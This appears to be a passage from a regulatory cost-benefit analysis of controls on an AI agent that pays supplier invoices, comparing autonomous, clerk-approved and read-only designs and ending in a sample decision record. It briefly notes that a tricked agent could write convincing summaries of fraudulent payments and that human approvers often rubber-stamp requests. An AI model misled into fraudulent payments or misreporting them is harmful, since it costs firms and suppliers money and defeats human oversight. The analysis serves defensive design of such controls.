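The company must therefore replace A with C, and can then refuse B. If C doesn't work, the company has to use B and can't go back to A. Once C is available, the company can rule out D without using the ratio, because D costs more than C and makes more wrong payments.

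These ratios count every loss as harm to other people. If the company bears the losses, C saves the company $0.5m a year compared with A, and it should choose C even without a law. The duty matters more if suppliers or insurers bear the losses, or if the manager who picks the agent sees only the running cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts a firm's own savings from the cost of a safety measure. By that method, if the company bore half the losses, the net cost of moving from C to B would be $0.35m and the benefit to others $0.05m, a ratio of 7.

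### How easily the result changes

HSE expects firms to vary their assumptions, especially when they use a calculation to show that a measure isn't worthwhile. Replacing A with C would still be mandatory if C prevented only 14 wrong payments a year instead of 140.

The refusal of B is much more fragile. The clerks in B cost $0.6m a year, or $3 per invoice, which is six minutes at $30 an hour. Any one of these changes would make B mandatory:

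| Assumption | Figure used | B becomes mandatory at |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments under C | 60 a year | 67 or more |
| Average loss | $5,000 | About $6,700 or more |
| Clerk's time per draft | 6 minutes | 5 minutes or less |
| Annual cost of running the agent | $0.4m | $0.3m or less |

A reviewer should start with the clerks' time, which is easy to check. HSE also says that a cost-benefit calculation can't be the only argument for refusing a measure and can't undermine established good practice. If approval by a second person is good practice for this kind of payment, the company couldn't justify omitting it with a ratio of 4 alone.

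The company also has options besides B and C. Suppose the largest 5% of invoices account for half of C's losses. Having clerks check only those 10,000 payments would cost $30,000 a year. If the clerks caught 80% of the errors, the checks would avoid $120,000 of losses, and the company would have to add them. It should therefore find out how its losses vary with invoice size.

### When rank and measurement disagree

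C ranks higher in the hierarchy of hazard controls because the model that reads strangers' documents can't pay anyone. B has the lower measured risk if clerks catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, but C is safer if they catch less than 70%.

People who approve routine requests often stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding tool. Each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If the clerks rejected only 13.6% of wrong payments, B would make about 173 wrong payments a year.

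Anthropic was announcing an automatic replacement for these approvals, so it had an interest in the result. A clerk comparing an invoice with an order also has an easier job than someone judging a computer command. But B should have to prove that its clerks are paying attention. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would reject a claim about an agent's level of autonomy if the logs showed that people approved its actions reflexively.

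The clerk also needs to see the original invoice and the bank details on file, because a tricked agent could write a convincing summary of a fraudulent payment. The refinery rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations similarly requires certain layers of protection to be independent of each other and of whatever starts an accident.

Rare disasters could reverse the measured ranking of B and C. If B carried a 1% yearly chance of a $10m loss that C's rules made impossible, that risk would have an expected cost of $0.1m a year, cancelling B's whole advantage. But C can fail in rare ways too. For example, a bug in its payment software could cause it to pay a whole day's invoices twice.

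### What a test can settle

By the usual sample-size formula, the company needs about 21,000 invoices per option to distinguish A from C. That is less than six weeks' worth, and the company can use old invoices. Distinguishing B from C takes about 392,000 per option, or nearly two years' worth. The clerks' time alone would cost about $1.2m, but the difference between B and C is worth $0.1m a year.

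Running both options on the same invoices could cut this to about 79,000 at best. The reduction would probably be much smaller, because tired clerks and a model that misreads invoices make different mistakes.

Published tests are far too small to help. The invoice-screening task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, scores 60 invoices. Option A would have a 94% chance of making no wrong payments on 60 invoices.

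The company could assess B more cheaply by testing the clerks directly. It could mix 500 wrong drafts with 2,000 correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the clerks catch. This would take about 250 hours and cost $7,500. If they caught 400, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, enough to show that they caught more than 70% in the test. However, a clerk who sees one wrong draft in five will be more alert than one who sees one in a thousand, so the result would probably make B look better than it is.

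When affordable tests can't separate two options, rank is a reasonable way to choose between them. Here it favours C.

### If the law bars refusals based only on cost

Under California's bar on refusing an alternative over cost alone, the company couldn't reject B just because of the extra $0.4m. The draft definition of feasibility for AI would also rule out that reason, since suppliers would still get paid.

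The company could instead offer C as a substitute for B. C would probably pass California's test of equal or higher inherent safety, but it would fail the paired test suggested for an AI version, because the company's own best estimate is that C makes 20 more wrong payments a year.

The requirement would work poorly if it forced the company to spend $400,000 and rely on clerks' attention to avoid $100,000 of losses. A drafter could prevent this by letting a firm that has already removed the main hazard refuse a further safeguard based on the cost ratio alone. The exception should cover only financial losses that the firm can repay.

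### The decision record

This record assumes the law uses gross disproportion with *k* set to 3. It follows Hsu and colleagues' proposal in its entries on the model's access, the person responsible, the period of validity and the events that end it. The entry on the review team follows California's refinery rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt C; reject A, B and D |
| Purpose and floor | Pay suppliers the right amount by the due date; 98% on time |
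| Trigger | Software will send money without a person's approval |
| Configuration | The model can read invoices and do nothing else. The bank accepts payments only to accounts on file. Two people must approve any change to those accounts |
| Review team | An accounts clerk, a payments engineer and an outside tester |
| Tests | On 21,000 past invoices, A made 21 wrong payments and C made 6. Clerks caught 400 of 500 planted errors |
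| Why not A | C avoids $0.7m of losses for $0.2m |
| Why not B | It would cost $0.4m more than C to avoid $0.1m, a ratio of 4 against a limit of 3 |
| Why not D | It costs more than C and makes more wrong payments |
| Weakest point | C's true error rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.06%, and B becomes mandatory at about 0.033% |
| Dissent | The clerk prefers B, because staff notice when a familiar supplier's request looks odd |
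| Next step | By 31 March, report whether clerks should check the largest 5% of payments |
| Fallback | If C fails, clerks approve every payment |
| Responsible | The finance director, who certifies that this record lists every comparative test |
| Valid | 11 January 2027 to 10 January 2028 |
| Reopen early if | The software gains a permission, a new model does worse on the tests, a fraudulent payment gets through, or C makes more than 33 wrong payments in six months |

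### Changing one fact

Suppose the company had stated its purpose more narrowly, as "an autonomous agent that settles invoices and answers suppliers' questions without staff". B and D would fail because they use staff. C would fail because it can't answer questions and sends unusual invoices to a clerk. Only A would be left, and the company would make 140 more wrong payments a year than with C, at a cost of $0.7m.

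A reviewer could reject this purpose by pointing to C. The company could then answer suppliers' questions with a separate model that has no access to payments.

**A cheaper model.** Suppose instead that the company adopts C in January, and in July the cost of running the frontier agent halves to $0.2m a year. B now costs $0.8m, $0.2m more than C, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and B becomes mandatory. A also gets cheaper, but the company can't switch to it because C still avoids $0.7m more in losses than A for an extra $0.4m.

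If the rule guarantees a year without forced switches, the company can keep C until its analysis expires in January 2028. It may then have to replace a model that can only read invoices with a far more powerful one that drafts payments after reading strangers' emails, just because the latter became cheaper. Before requiring that, the reviewer should ask for evidence that clerks still catch wrong drafts in normal work, when only about one draft in a thousand is wrong.
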